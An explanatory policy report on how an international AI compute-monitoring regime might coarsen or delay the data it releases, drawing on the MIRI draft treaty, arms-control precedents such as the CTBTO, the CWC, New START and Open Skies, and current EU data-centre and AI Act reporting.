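# Coarsened and Time-Delayed Release of International AI Monitoring Data

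## What would an international AI monitoring system collect, and why blur or delay it?

Under an international AI monitoring system, states would report facts about their largest AI computing facilities to a shared body. Each government could use the reports to check that the others are keeping an agreement, or to get warning that someone is building a dangerous model. Most of these facts concern hardware, because chips and buildings are easier to count than software or ideas. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model, and the biggest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw many megawatts of power.

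No international AI monitoring system operates as of December 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) calls for further research, testing and talks with public authorities before the two countries could settle on practical ways of checking each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices such checks would need.

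Monitoring data would also contain secrets. A company does not want rivals to know when it is training its next model, and a government does not want adversaries to know which data centres serve its armed forces. One remedy is coarsening, or making data less detailed before release. Another is an embargo, which withholds the data from a given audience for a fixed period. Differential privacy (adding random noise to published statistics) and encrypted computation (getting an answer without seeing the underlying data) can also protect secrets, but coarsening and delay are simpler, and statistical offices have long experience with both. However, either one can also hide the events that the system is meant to detect.

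### What states would report

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

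The draft measures the total computation used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). States would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring and prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a lower ceiling of 10^23. These limits, known as compute thresholds, are low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 as of 2025.

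Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this limit with the 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP thresholds in mind. Running at half its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster of 16 would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold undetected but would struggle to reach the upper one.

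Under the draft the secretariat, meaning the technical staff who receive and check the data, would collect or could demand the following:

- Chip inventories and locations. Each state files a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start and updates it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they connect. States also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
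- Electricity use, together with heat and network traffic. Instruments at the site can take these readings continuously.
- Computing use. Operators can be required to declare what their chips are doing, and the secretariat can have a declared job run again to see whether the declaration holds.
- Training runs. States report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with an estimate of its size and supervised access to the code and training data.

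The draft is weakest on incidents, because it contains no general duty to report accidents or near misses involving AI. The closest provisions give whistleblowers protected channels and require national agencies to pass on accidental discoveries in restricted fields of research. Anyone designing an international incident report would have to borrow from domestic law.

The quantities are most useful in combination. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of computing are what the operator claims and that no undeclared uses exist, in known data centres or hidden ones. At a known site, this is largely a matter of comparing figures. The chip inventory determines how much computing the site could do in a week, power readings indicate how much it did, and the declared jobs should add up to the same amount. A gap suggests unreported work. Blurring any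 of these figures means the gap must be larger to be detected.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a lighter agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. Neither country could allow a run above that threshold to go ahead undeclared or unmonitored, but each could train models of any size as long as the other knew. Daley does not specify the threshold. He acknowledges that the agreement would appeal only if neither side expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a leader who expected that would have no reason to give warning. To work, the agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services.

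The two proposals differ in what counts as a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the agreement even if its operator declares it, so the checker needs an accurate figure for the run's size. In Daley's case, the same run is allowed if declared and is a violation only if it is undeclared and above the declaration threshold, so the checker needs enough detail to match observed activity to a declaration. Early notice is also the only benefit to each side in Daley's case, so delaying the data between the two governments would leave them little reason to sign.

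### Who receives the data

The secretariat, member governments and the public can receive the data at different levels of detail and at different times. The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system already treats these audiences differently.

In the MIRI draft, the secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, sees nearly everything and must pass all that it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members get much less. They may receive summaries of the tests the secretariat runs on new models, and the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can invite selected members into its discussions and show them the sensitive material they need. The public gets test details only if the secretariat's Director-General judges that release may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A third country that joined would therefore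 depend heavily on its own intelligence services, or on the United States and China themselves, to learn that either of the two had cheated.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to the full agreement that starts with coarser data. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, and would notify each other before major training runs. Other countries would volunteer only the number of data centres and large models above agreed thresholds, without their names, sizes or locations.

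Daley's proposal would give the secretariat, a staff answering to both governments, a narrower set of data, limited to certain agreed records of how the chips were used. The secretariat would check these against the chip registers and other evidence, and could ask for managed access to a site if it found signs of a breach. For sensitive assessments of how well the monitoring works, a trusted panel would keep the methods secret and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

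These divisions affect detection delay, the time from the start of a violation to the moment someone able to respond learns of it. Giving the public only a rough total a year late does not lengthen this delay if the secretariat and the governments have exact figures the same day, because the public cannot order an inspection. The delay grows when the people who have to act also receive blurred or late data.

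### One record, blurred step by step

A hypothetical data centre outside a provincial city has 12,480 H100-equivalents. The secretariat holds its coordinates, its chip count and its hourly power readings for the second week of March. The readings show 11 megawatts until noon on Wednesday, when they rise to 15, and they return to 11 at noon on Friday. The operator has declared a training run for those 48 hours, using 4,800 of the chips and totalling 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, that run is lawful with approval because it is slightly below the size at which runs are banned.

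| Step | What the secretariat does | What is left of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Adds the site to the country's 30 others and releases one total | 412,480 H100-equivalents nationwide; the site is 3 per cent of the figure and has no location |
| Size band | Gives a range in place of the exact chip count | 10,000 to 100,000 chips |
| Rounding | Rounds the size of the run to the nearest power of ten | 10^24 FLOP |
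| Suppression | Leaves the province's line blank in a regional table, because the province has only one site | Nothing for the province |
| Averaging over time | Replaces 168 hourly power readings with their mean | 12.1 megawatts for the week |
| Embargo | Withholds the whole record for six months | Every figure intact, in September |

Each step removes different information. The size band still shows that a substantial data centre exists, but the operator could increase its chips eightfold without leaving the band. Rounding can hide a violation near the threshold, because the lawful run of 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP and a forbidden one of 1.3 × 10^24 both become 10^24. Suppression protects the lone operator completely, but readers can't learn even whether the site is large or small.

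Averaging hides how power use changes within the week. The training run shows up as a two-day jump in power, but that jump raises the weekly mean by only 1.1 megawatts, and the quarterly mean by less than 0.1 if nothing else happens that quarter. The reporting interval, the time covered by one report, often determines how much detail is lost, even if no one decides to blur the data. A quarterly report with a single figure for power, for example, already gives a quarterly average.

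An embargo delays the release of the figures without changing them. The delay adds to the reporting interval. If the site reports quarterly and the six-month embargo runs from the end of the quarter, the March record reaches its audience at the end of September. A run that began on January 1 would be reported nine months after it started. A secretariat could combine several of these steps, for instance by publishing national totals in bands, two quarters late.

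### Why states want less detail released

States were reluctant to share military details long before AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons, even when a deal would save both sides money, mainly because inspections can reveal too much. In the paper's view, fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is insufficient because a state can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack the base. Written reports carry a milder form of the same risk, since a reader may infer things the state never meant to disclose.

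Their model has one state, A, that monitors and another, B, that may arm in secret. In each period an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, A notices the attempt with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides a surplus S by sparing them arming and conflict. Where A relies on its own intelligence, B can be kept honest if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

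G is the difference for B between being newly armed and being punished, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either through monitoring or because B's new weapons become obvious. The right side is B's expected profit from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for τ. When A's own intelligence falls short of that minimum, B has to be more open. A similar condition then applies, along with a maximum, because B cannot safely accept openness that reveals so much that A would rather use the knowledge to attack or rearm than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only when the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

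Coarsening makes cheating harder to detect, but it also makes the data less useful to an adversary. It helps when it greatly reduces the data's usefulness to an adversary while making cheating only slightly harder to detect. Coe and Vaynman describe such a case from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators found a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Inspections that both governments had earlier thought too dangerous became acceptable.

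Delay instead enters the model through the length of each period, which Coe and Vaynman assume is short so that A can react quickly. An embargo in effect lengthens the period, and the longer it lasts, the better B's chance of finishing before A looks. As λ approaches 1, the term in square brackets also approaches 1, whatever the value of τ. Monitoring then has no influence on B's decision, however detailed the data. This extends their model beyond its assumptions, but it implies that for AI, more precise data cannot make up for a report that arrives after the run is over.

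Proof and secrecy conflict most where permitted and forbidden activities share a facility. Daley draws here on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking which will see commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Checking has to be intrusive when the forbidden use looks like the permitted one, and intrusive checking exposes a lot of unrelated information when the technology is also used across much of industry or the armed forces.

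AI data centres are conspicuous like missile silos, because they are big and use a lot of power, but have mixed uses like fermenters. One cluster may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley argues that a monitor confirming that a run stayed below a threshold could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work. Even a series of totals might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

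Some of these facts are more worth hiding than others. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the press already reports on many of those above 100,000. Hiding the location of such a site from a rival government therefore protects very little. The sensitive information is how the operator uses the chips from hour to hour, which is also what would expose a forbidden training run.

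States could give a neutral body full access and have it announce only whether each state is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would work in principle but give two reasons why states may refuse: the body might be biased and withhold evidence of cheating, or an adversary might penetrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s. The MIRI draft addresses the fear of bias by sending all the data to Washington and Beijing, but this gives up on keeping their secrets from each other. A state that fears penetration will want even the secretariat to receive only coarse data. That is the worst place to blur the data, because nobody outside the country would then have the exact figures.

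Daley expects the pressures to reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts its data, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which means more intrusive monitoring and more fear of espionage. He proposes testing, before negotiating positions harden, what each monitoring method can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Speed matters because a system that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

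## How do existing treaties blur or delay what they release?

Governments have negotiated how much detail to release, and how late, in treaties on nuclear tests, chemical plants, strategic missiles and reconnaissance flights. The treaties differ a great deal, mainly because each kind of data exposes different secrets.

| Treaty | What the checkers get | How soon | What others get |
|---|---|---|---|
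| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Every member state: raw readings from more than 300 stations | Raw data in near real time; analysis in hours to days | Researchers: selected data under contract. Tsunami centres: live data from some stations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, for common industrial chemicals | Secretariat: national totals to three figures, and a size band for each site | Plans 60 days before the year starts; results up to 90 days after it ends | Other member states: a list of sites on request, without the size bands |
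| New START | The United States and Russia: twice-yearly data, notices of changes, flight measurements, inspections | Notices within days | The public: three totals per country, one to four months old |
| Open Skies | Any member state: photographs showing detail down to 30 centimetres | At least one day; up to ten or so for film | Only member states have a right to copies |

### Nuclear tests: everything to every member

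The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It has not entered into force because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network is already operating. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects the data. Most of the stations record waves travelling through the ground, sea or air, which show where and when an explosion happened. A smaller group, the radionuclide stations, measures radioactive particles and gases in the air, the only data that can prove an explosion was nuclear.

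An official guide, the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, sets out the timetable:

- One hour after an event, computers issue a first list of what happened and where, using the main seismic and underwater-sound stations.
- At four hours a second list adds extra seismic stations and infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear.
- At six hours a third list adds whatever has come in since.
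- Within two days, human analysts correct the automatic results and issue a reviewed bulletin.
- About three days after a radionuclide station collects a sample, experts issue a reviewed report on what was in the air.

The three days in the last item are counted from the sample, and before that the wind can take days or weeks to carry particles to a station. A government may therefore know the place, time, depth and size of an explosion within hours but wait weeks to learn whether it was nuclear. This delay is not deliberate. When the staff can choose, they send rough results early and correct them later, so governments do not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

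Member states have a right to all the raw data as well as the bulletins, because the treaty leaves them to judge whether a country has broken the ban. The CTBTO analyses events but does not make that judgement, and governments cannot make it from a summary. The CTBTO also gives governments software and training so that they can interpret the data.

Access for everyone else is much narrower. Under the rules in the CTBTO's *vDec*, a research organisation must describe its project and sign a confidentiality contract. It then receives only the data its study needs, for a limited period and area. No more than three named people may request data under the contract. They can publish their findings but cannot publish the raw readings or pass them on.

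Member states loosened these rules after two disasters. The network recorded the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, but at the time the CTBTO had no arrangement for sharing such data. *Nuclear Testing* (2023), a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says the tsunami helped persuade member states to allow some sharing for civil purposes. By 2015 about 100 stations were sending data to tsunami-warning centres in 13 countries.

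That exception covered seismic and underwater-sound data, so it did not apply to radiation readings when the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan began leaking in March 2011. The CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response* recounts that a radionuclide station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant, detected iodine-131 and caesium-137 the day after the earthquake. The organisation sent the readings to member states daily but did not release them to the public. *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, by the journalist Declan Butler, attributes this to the organisation's mandate, under which members had authorised it to publish radionuclide data about nuclear tests but not about accidents.

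The restriction soon began to loosen. Austria decided to publish some of the data itself, in summaries and forecasts. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish defence scientist with access to the readings, told Butler that all the data should be open and that Swedish law let his country do as it liked with it. On 17 March the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization asked for access, and the CTBTO began sharing its readings and analysis with them. In 2012 the CTBTO joined the standing committee through which international agencies coordinate their response to nuclear emergencies.

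Fukushima showed that a rule giving detailed data to many governments and little to the public is vulnerable, because any one of those governments can release the data. About 120 member states were using it in 2011. The episode also gives some support to worries about early release. De Geer judged from the first samples that no large meltdown had yet happened, because they contained little zirconium or barium, but investigators later established that three reactor cores had melted.

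### When Russia's stations went silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. Four stations in the network registered an event at the same time (The Moscow Times, 2019). The two radionuclide stations nearest the site, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. A simulation posted by the head of the CTBTO suggested that this was just before any particles from the blast were likely to reach them (The Moscow Times, 2019). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data by 13 August. Two more had resumed by 20 August.

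Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the odds of five stations failing independently within days of each other. According to Pollack's summary in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), he found this extraordinarily unlikely.

Russia could do this because host countries operate the stations on their own territory, as The Independent noted at the time. The Defence Ministry, which ran the stations in this case, had also carried out the missile test. A deputy foreign minister then argued that sending the data was voluntary and that weapons development was not the organisation's business.

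Russia's likely motive was to hide what the particles could reveal about the design of a new weapon, since it had already admitted the explosion and the release of radiation. Reactors, atomic batteries and bombs each leave a different mix of isotopes, and Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) explained that the mix can be detailed enough for scientists to model the device that exploded.

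Outsiders learned a fair amount anyway. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute used satellite images and ship-tracking records to conclude that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Stations in Mongolia and northern China were well placed to sample the cloud, and member states were entitled to whatever those stations found. Russia's own weather service then published a list of isotopes detected in a nearby city, including strontium-91 and barium-140. Pollack took the list to confirm that the accident involved nuclear fission, which ruled out a simple atomic battery. But the list was not enough to say much about the engine, so Russia may have kept the secret it cared about most.

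The outage was also conspicuous, because people notice as soon as a station that reports every day stops. If Russia had only had to send the CTBTO a quarterly average, it could have switched off five stations for ten days and few people outside the country would have had reason to ask why.

### Chemical plants: a size band and an inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers some chemicals that have both military and commercial uses. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have killed people in war, and manufacturers now use them to make plastics and farm chemicals. Triethanolamine, a starting material for nitrogen mustard gas, is an ingredient of shampoo, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that checks compliance. The convention puts these widely traded chemicals in a group called Schedule 3.

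The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a government to declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The declaration names the owner, address, chemical and purpose. For the amount produced, it gives only one of five size bands. Some simple arithmetic shows how much growth each band could hide:

| Size band, tonnes a year | Largest hidden increase, tonnes | As a multiple |
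|---|---|---|
| 30 to 200 | 170 | 6.7 times |
| 200 to 1,000 | 800 | 5 times |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 times |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 10 times |
| Above 100,000 | No limit | No limit |

The bands alone are a poor guide to how fast a site is expanding. A plant could grow from 1,100 tonnes to 9,900 without changing its declaration, while one that grew from 950 to 1,050 would have to declare a higher band.

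Each government also reports national totals, so the secretariat does not have to rely on size bands alone. Under the rounding rule in OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), governments report quantities to three significant figures, so 41,240 tonnes becomes 41,200. This changes a figure by at most half of one per cent. If one of the country's plants then raises its output from 2,000 tonnes to 9,000, its size band stays the same, but the national total rises to 48,200. The secretariat can see that production has grown, but not at which plant.

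This cross-check fails if another plant cuts its output by 7,000 tonnes in the same year, because the total doesn't change. If the country has only one producer, the total reveals that plant's output, so the band hides nothing from the secretariat. Governments have also never agreed on guidelines for adding up national production of Schedule 3 chemicals, according to the OPCW handbook, so the totals may be less comparable than their three-figure precision suggests.

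Trade records have a similar problem. Governments report how much of each chemical they import from and export to each country, writing "<30 tonnes" for small amounts. The secretariat compares the importer's figure with the exporter's, and mismatches have long been a problem. One country may count a mixture that the other leaves out, a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or someone may confuse the units. These discrepancies can be far larger than the detail lost to rounding.

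Governments must declare each site's planned production at least 60 days before the year begins, and anything added to the plan at least five days before it starts, so the secretariat learns of honest activity in advance. Governments then have until 90 days after the end of the year to report what their plants actually made, so production on 1 January can go unreported for 15 months. This later report serves to check the plan.

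The bands are tolerable mainly because the lowest one ends at 200 tonnes, the amount above which inspectors may visit a site. The UK government's guidance for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), still gives the same thresholds of 30 tonnes for a declaration and 200 for a possible inspection. The match is imperfect because the inspection threshold applies to the combined total of a site's declarable Schedule 3 chemicals. A site making 150 tonnes each of two such chemicals would be in the lowest band for both and still qualify for a visit.

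Making a Schedule 3 chemical is legal in any amount, so the violation that matters is using the chemical or the plant for weapons, which production figures cannot show. Inspectors look for it on site, where they check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous category. They give the government 120 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. The convention limits a country to three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its number of declared sites, with a maximum of 20 in total, so a country with 100 sites can receive at most eight.

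The band keeps a company's exact output confidential, and other member states don't receive even the band. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can ask the secretariat for a list of declared sites with names, addresses, activities and chemicals, but not amounts. The convention requires more detail for more dangerous chemicals. Sites handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which have fewer ordinary uses, face declaration thresholds as low as one kilogram and must report quantities to three significant figures.

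### Missiles: exact data for the rival, totals for the public

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 5 February 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026. It followed a 1991 treaty that had lapsed in December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States retaliated by withholding data that the two governments had been exchanging. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists the withheld data as the twice-yearly data update, notices about the status or location of nuclear forces, and telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight. The United States also suspended inspections. While the treaty was working normally, each side sent notices within days of a change, so the other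 did not have to wait for the next half-yearly update to learn that a missile had moved.

The public got very little of the New START data. Hans Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, complained that the first official release had "just six numbers", three for each country, whereas the earlier treaty had produced extensive tables. Nobody could work out from the six numbers how many of any particular missile Russia had. A typical release, the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), listed 494 deployed missiles and bombers for Russia, 1,492 warheads on them, and 881 launchers and bombers in all. The American figures were 812, 1,737 and 1,040.

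Publication also came late. The first totals were current as of 5 February 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* notes that the two governments had to exchange them by 22 March. The archive of fact sheets in the US State Department's *New START* dates the public release to 1 June, when the figures were 116 days old. The delay had shrunk to 36 days by April 2012. Between updates, the published figures could still be months old. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2015), dated 1 January, carried figures from the previous September.

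Still, the six numbers were well chosen, because they covered the three quantities that the treaty capped, including the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Any reader could see whether a country admitted to exceeding a limit. Only the two governments could check whether the reports were honest, since that required knowing where the weapons were supposed to be and inspecting them. They were also the only ones able to respond to a violation, so making the public version late and coarse did little harm to detection.

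The arrangement was also fragile because each government gave exact data in return for exact data, and once one side stopped, the other did too. The test-ban network held up better in 2019 because the remaining stations, in dozens of countries, kept transmitting.

### Reconnaissance flights: enough detail to recognise a tank

The Treaty on Open Skies lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The treaty contains the clearest example of a limit on detail based on what the observer needs to know.

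The limit is on ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate. *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) allows a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for heat-sensing scanners and three metres for radar. *Open Skies*, a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that at the 30-centimetre camera limit, an analyst looking at overlapping pairs of photographs can recognise different types of land vehicle, which is necessary for counting an army's equipment.

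A tank about seven metres long would span some 23 units of detail at that resolution, but only two or three on radar, too few to detect single vehicles reliably. The radar resolution came more from bargaining than from any recognition task, since the Soviet Union had wanted ten metres. Radar was still a useful supplement because it works at night and through cloud.

The negotiators left open how to measure resolution, and later in 1992 the treaty's commission adopted a definition under which the cameras' actual resolution was closer to 60 centimetres, which halved the detail. UNIDIR found that an analyst could still tell a car from a truck or a tank. Members could therefore still count equipment, although they could no longer see its fine features.

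The treaty required sensors to reach the agreed resolution as well as not exceed it. A country could insist on supplying the aircraft for a flight over its own territory, but it then had to provide sensors at the full permitted capability. *When better resolution is not good: the treaty on open skies* therefore describes engineers working to achieve exactly the agreed resolution in changing weather and flight conditions.

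Delay in this treaty had a narrow purpose, which UNIDIR describes as preventing anyone from using the pictures to aim an attack almost in real time. Crews may not transmit images from the aircraft, and at least a day passes between taking a picture and handing it over. The deadlines for processing film are also short: three days after the aircraft reaches its exit point if the observed country arranges the processing, or ten days after the observing team leaves if that team does. Any other member can then ask for copies.

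A violator gained more from the warning before the flight. The visitors had to give 72 hours' notice of their arrival, and their hosts then had at least 24 hours between seeing the proposed route and the start of the flight. UNIDIR considered this long enough to hide mobile equipment, although some surprise remained. Fixed installations could not be moved out of view, and the hosts could not close off areas on grounds of national security.

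### Which features carry over to AI?

The test-ban treaty's open sharing of raw data is its hardest feature to copy. A seismometer records earthquakes and explosions but reveals almost nothing about what a country's factories make, so governments could give one another full access without revealing much else. With computing records, the readings that would expose a forbidden training run are also the sensitive ones. The test-ban network came closest to this situation at Nyonoksa, when for a few days its stations were about to record a secret weapons programme and the host country's stations stopped sending data.

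A government with monitoring devices in its data centres would have the same temptation and often the same physical control. Continuous reporting, as in the network, would make a gap visible at once, and measurements from outside the country, which the network also has, would limit what the host could hide. Fewer outside measurements are possible for AI. Satellites can see a large data centre, but it releases no particles that cross the border and show what its chips were computing.

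The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more practical model for protecting industrial secrets, provided the bands have the right boundaries. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can merge lawful and forbidden training runs, as it did for the hypothetical data centre. A size band ending at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would separate them while hiding nearly everything else about them. The declaration would still be an unverified claim by the operator. Chemical inspectors can look for a banned substance in a plant months after a declaration, but a training run may leave only files in the building, which the operator can copy elsewhere or delete.

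Advance declaration suits AI monitoring for the same reason. An annual report filed in March could describe training runs that ended more than a year earlier. A forecast, with a few days' notice of any change, would reach the secretariat while it could still ask questions or send someone. Dishonest operators would leave their runs out of the forecast, so the secretariat would need power readings or chip records to find them.

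New START gave exact data to two rivals and totals to everyone else, which resembles what Scher and colleagues propose for the United States and China. This arrangement suits two rival powers that can each inspect the other. However, the treaty's slow public timetable relied on arsenals changing slowly. Between March 2012 and September 2014, Russia's declared warheads rose by 10 per cent and its deployed missiles and bombers by 7 per cent, so a total four months old was still roughly right. AI companies are adding computing power much faster.

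The method Open Skies used to set its image resolution limit is more useful for AI than the limit itself. Its negotiators could ask what an analyst had to recognise and then decide how sharp the picture should be. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that guard against diversion of civilian nuclear material, set explicit goals for how much missing material inspectors should detect and how soon. For AI, the thing to recognise would be a large training run amid a data centre's ordinary work. An AI limit would need regular revision because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve, whereas a tank stays the same size. In Open Skies, any single member could block a change. Meanwhile, commercial imagery has improved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points out that anyone can now buy satellite pictures at 25 centimetres,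 sharper than the treaty allows its own aircraft to take.

The one-day delay would be harder to apply to AI monitoring. A day was long enough to prevent attacks guided by fresh pictures because the vehicles in them soon moved. News that a company has started training its next model stays useful to rivals until the model is released, which can take months. A delay long enough to protect that secret from a rival government could also keep the government from learning about the training run until it was over, even though the monitoring was meant to warn it.

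## How coarse and how late is the AI data that governments already collect?

Governments already collect some of the data an AI treaty would need, though for other reasons, such as saving energy and preventing accidents. The European Union collects yearly electricity figures from data centres and requires companies to notify it of the largest models. California collects reports of serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. In autumn 2026 companies and governments added two sets of voluntary promises. None of these arrangements includes an inventory of AI chips, on which the MIRI draft is based.

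### Electricity: yearly totals by country

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any EU data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database once a year. The report, due by 15 May, gives the site's name, owner and municipality, and its energy and water use over the previous calendar year. Electricity used on 31 December can therefore go unreported for four and a half months, and electricity used on 1 January for more than 16 months. The regulation also requires operators to report computing capacity, but uses a performance rating for ordinary server processors, which is a poor measure of AI chips' capacity.

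The public receives the total number of reporting sites, their total installed power, energy use and water use, and their average efficiency, for each country and for the EU as a whole. The database also sorts sites into five size classes by power. The table below converts these classes into AI chips. It assumes that each site is filled with H100s drawing 1.2 kilowatts each, as in the hypothetical data centre at its busiest, and that all the chips work on one training run at the half speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

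| Size class | Installed power | H100s at the top of the class | Time for them to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 100 to 500 kW | 400 | 4 weeks |
| Small | 500 kW to 1 MW | 800 | 2 weeks |
| Medium | 1 to 2 MW | 1,700 | 1 week |
| Large | 2 to 10 MW | 8,300 | 34 hours |
| Very large | Above 10 MW | No limit | Under 34 hours |

The regulation lists the lowest class, but sites in it do not have to report. A data centre just under the reporting floor could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about a month without appearing in the database. The top class includes both the hypothetical 15-megawatt site and any 1,000-megawatt campus, so once a site is in that class, its growth shows only in the national totals.

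The Commission can see the figures for every site, while each member state can see only those from its own territory, and both must keep them confidential. An international secretariat might work in a similar way. However, a government that suspected its neighbour of hiding something would see only the public totals for that country. Those totals can occasionally reveal a single site's figures, because the regulation requires a published average for a size class to cover at least three data centres but sets no minimum number of data centres for a country's total energy use.

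So far, missing reports have been a bigger problem than coarse ones. Operators had to file their 2023 figures by September 2024, and the European Commission published its analysis in July 2025, two and a half years after the earliest activity it covered. Only a minority of data centres had filed, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, and some member states had sent nothing. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes how Ireland, which has many data centres, had trouble collecting the figures. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* still judged the results to be probably the most complete data in the public domain.

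The second round, covering 2024, had a different problem. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the data. Operators' fear of exposure can thus damage a database even when the law limits publication to totals.

Gaps on this scale make the totals hard to compare from year to year. If 30 of a country's 100 similar sites report in one year and 40 in the next, the published total grows by a third even if no site has installed new chips. A treaty secretariat would need to know which sites reported each year before it could interpret a rise.

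How much the public can learn about an individual site depends on the country. EUDCA, the trade association for European data centres, points out that EU rules conflict. The directive behind the database requires member states to make operators publish facts about each site, including its owner, municipality and data traffic, while the regulation treats individual reports as confidential. Draft rules from the European Commission (2026) would give each data centre a label showing its name, operator and location, with letter grades for measures such as water efficiency. The label would help a monitor compile a list of sites but would not show how they use their chips.

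### Large models: notice within two weeks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to what a treaty would need because it covers training runs directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", one that could affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

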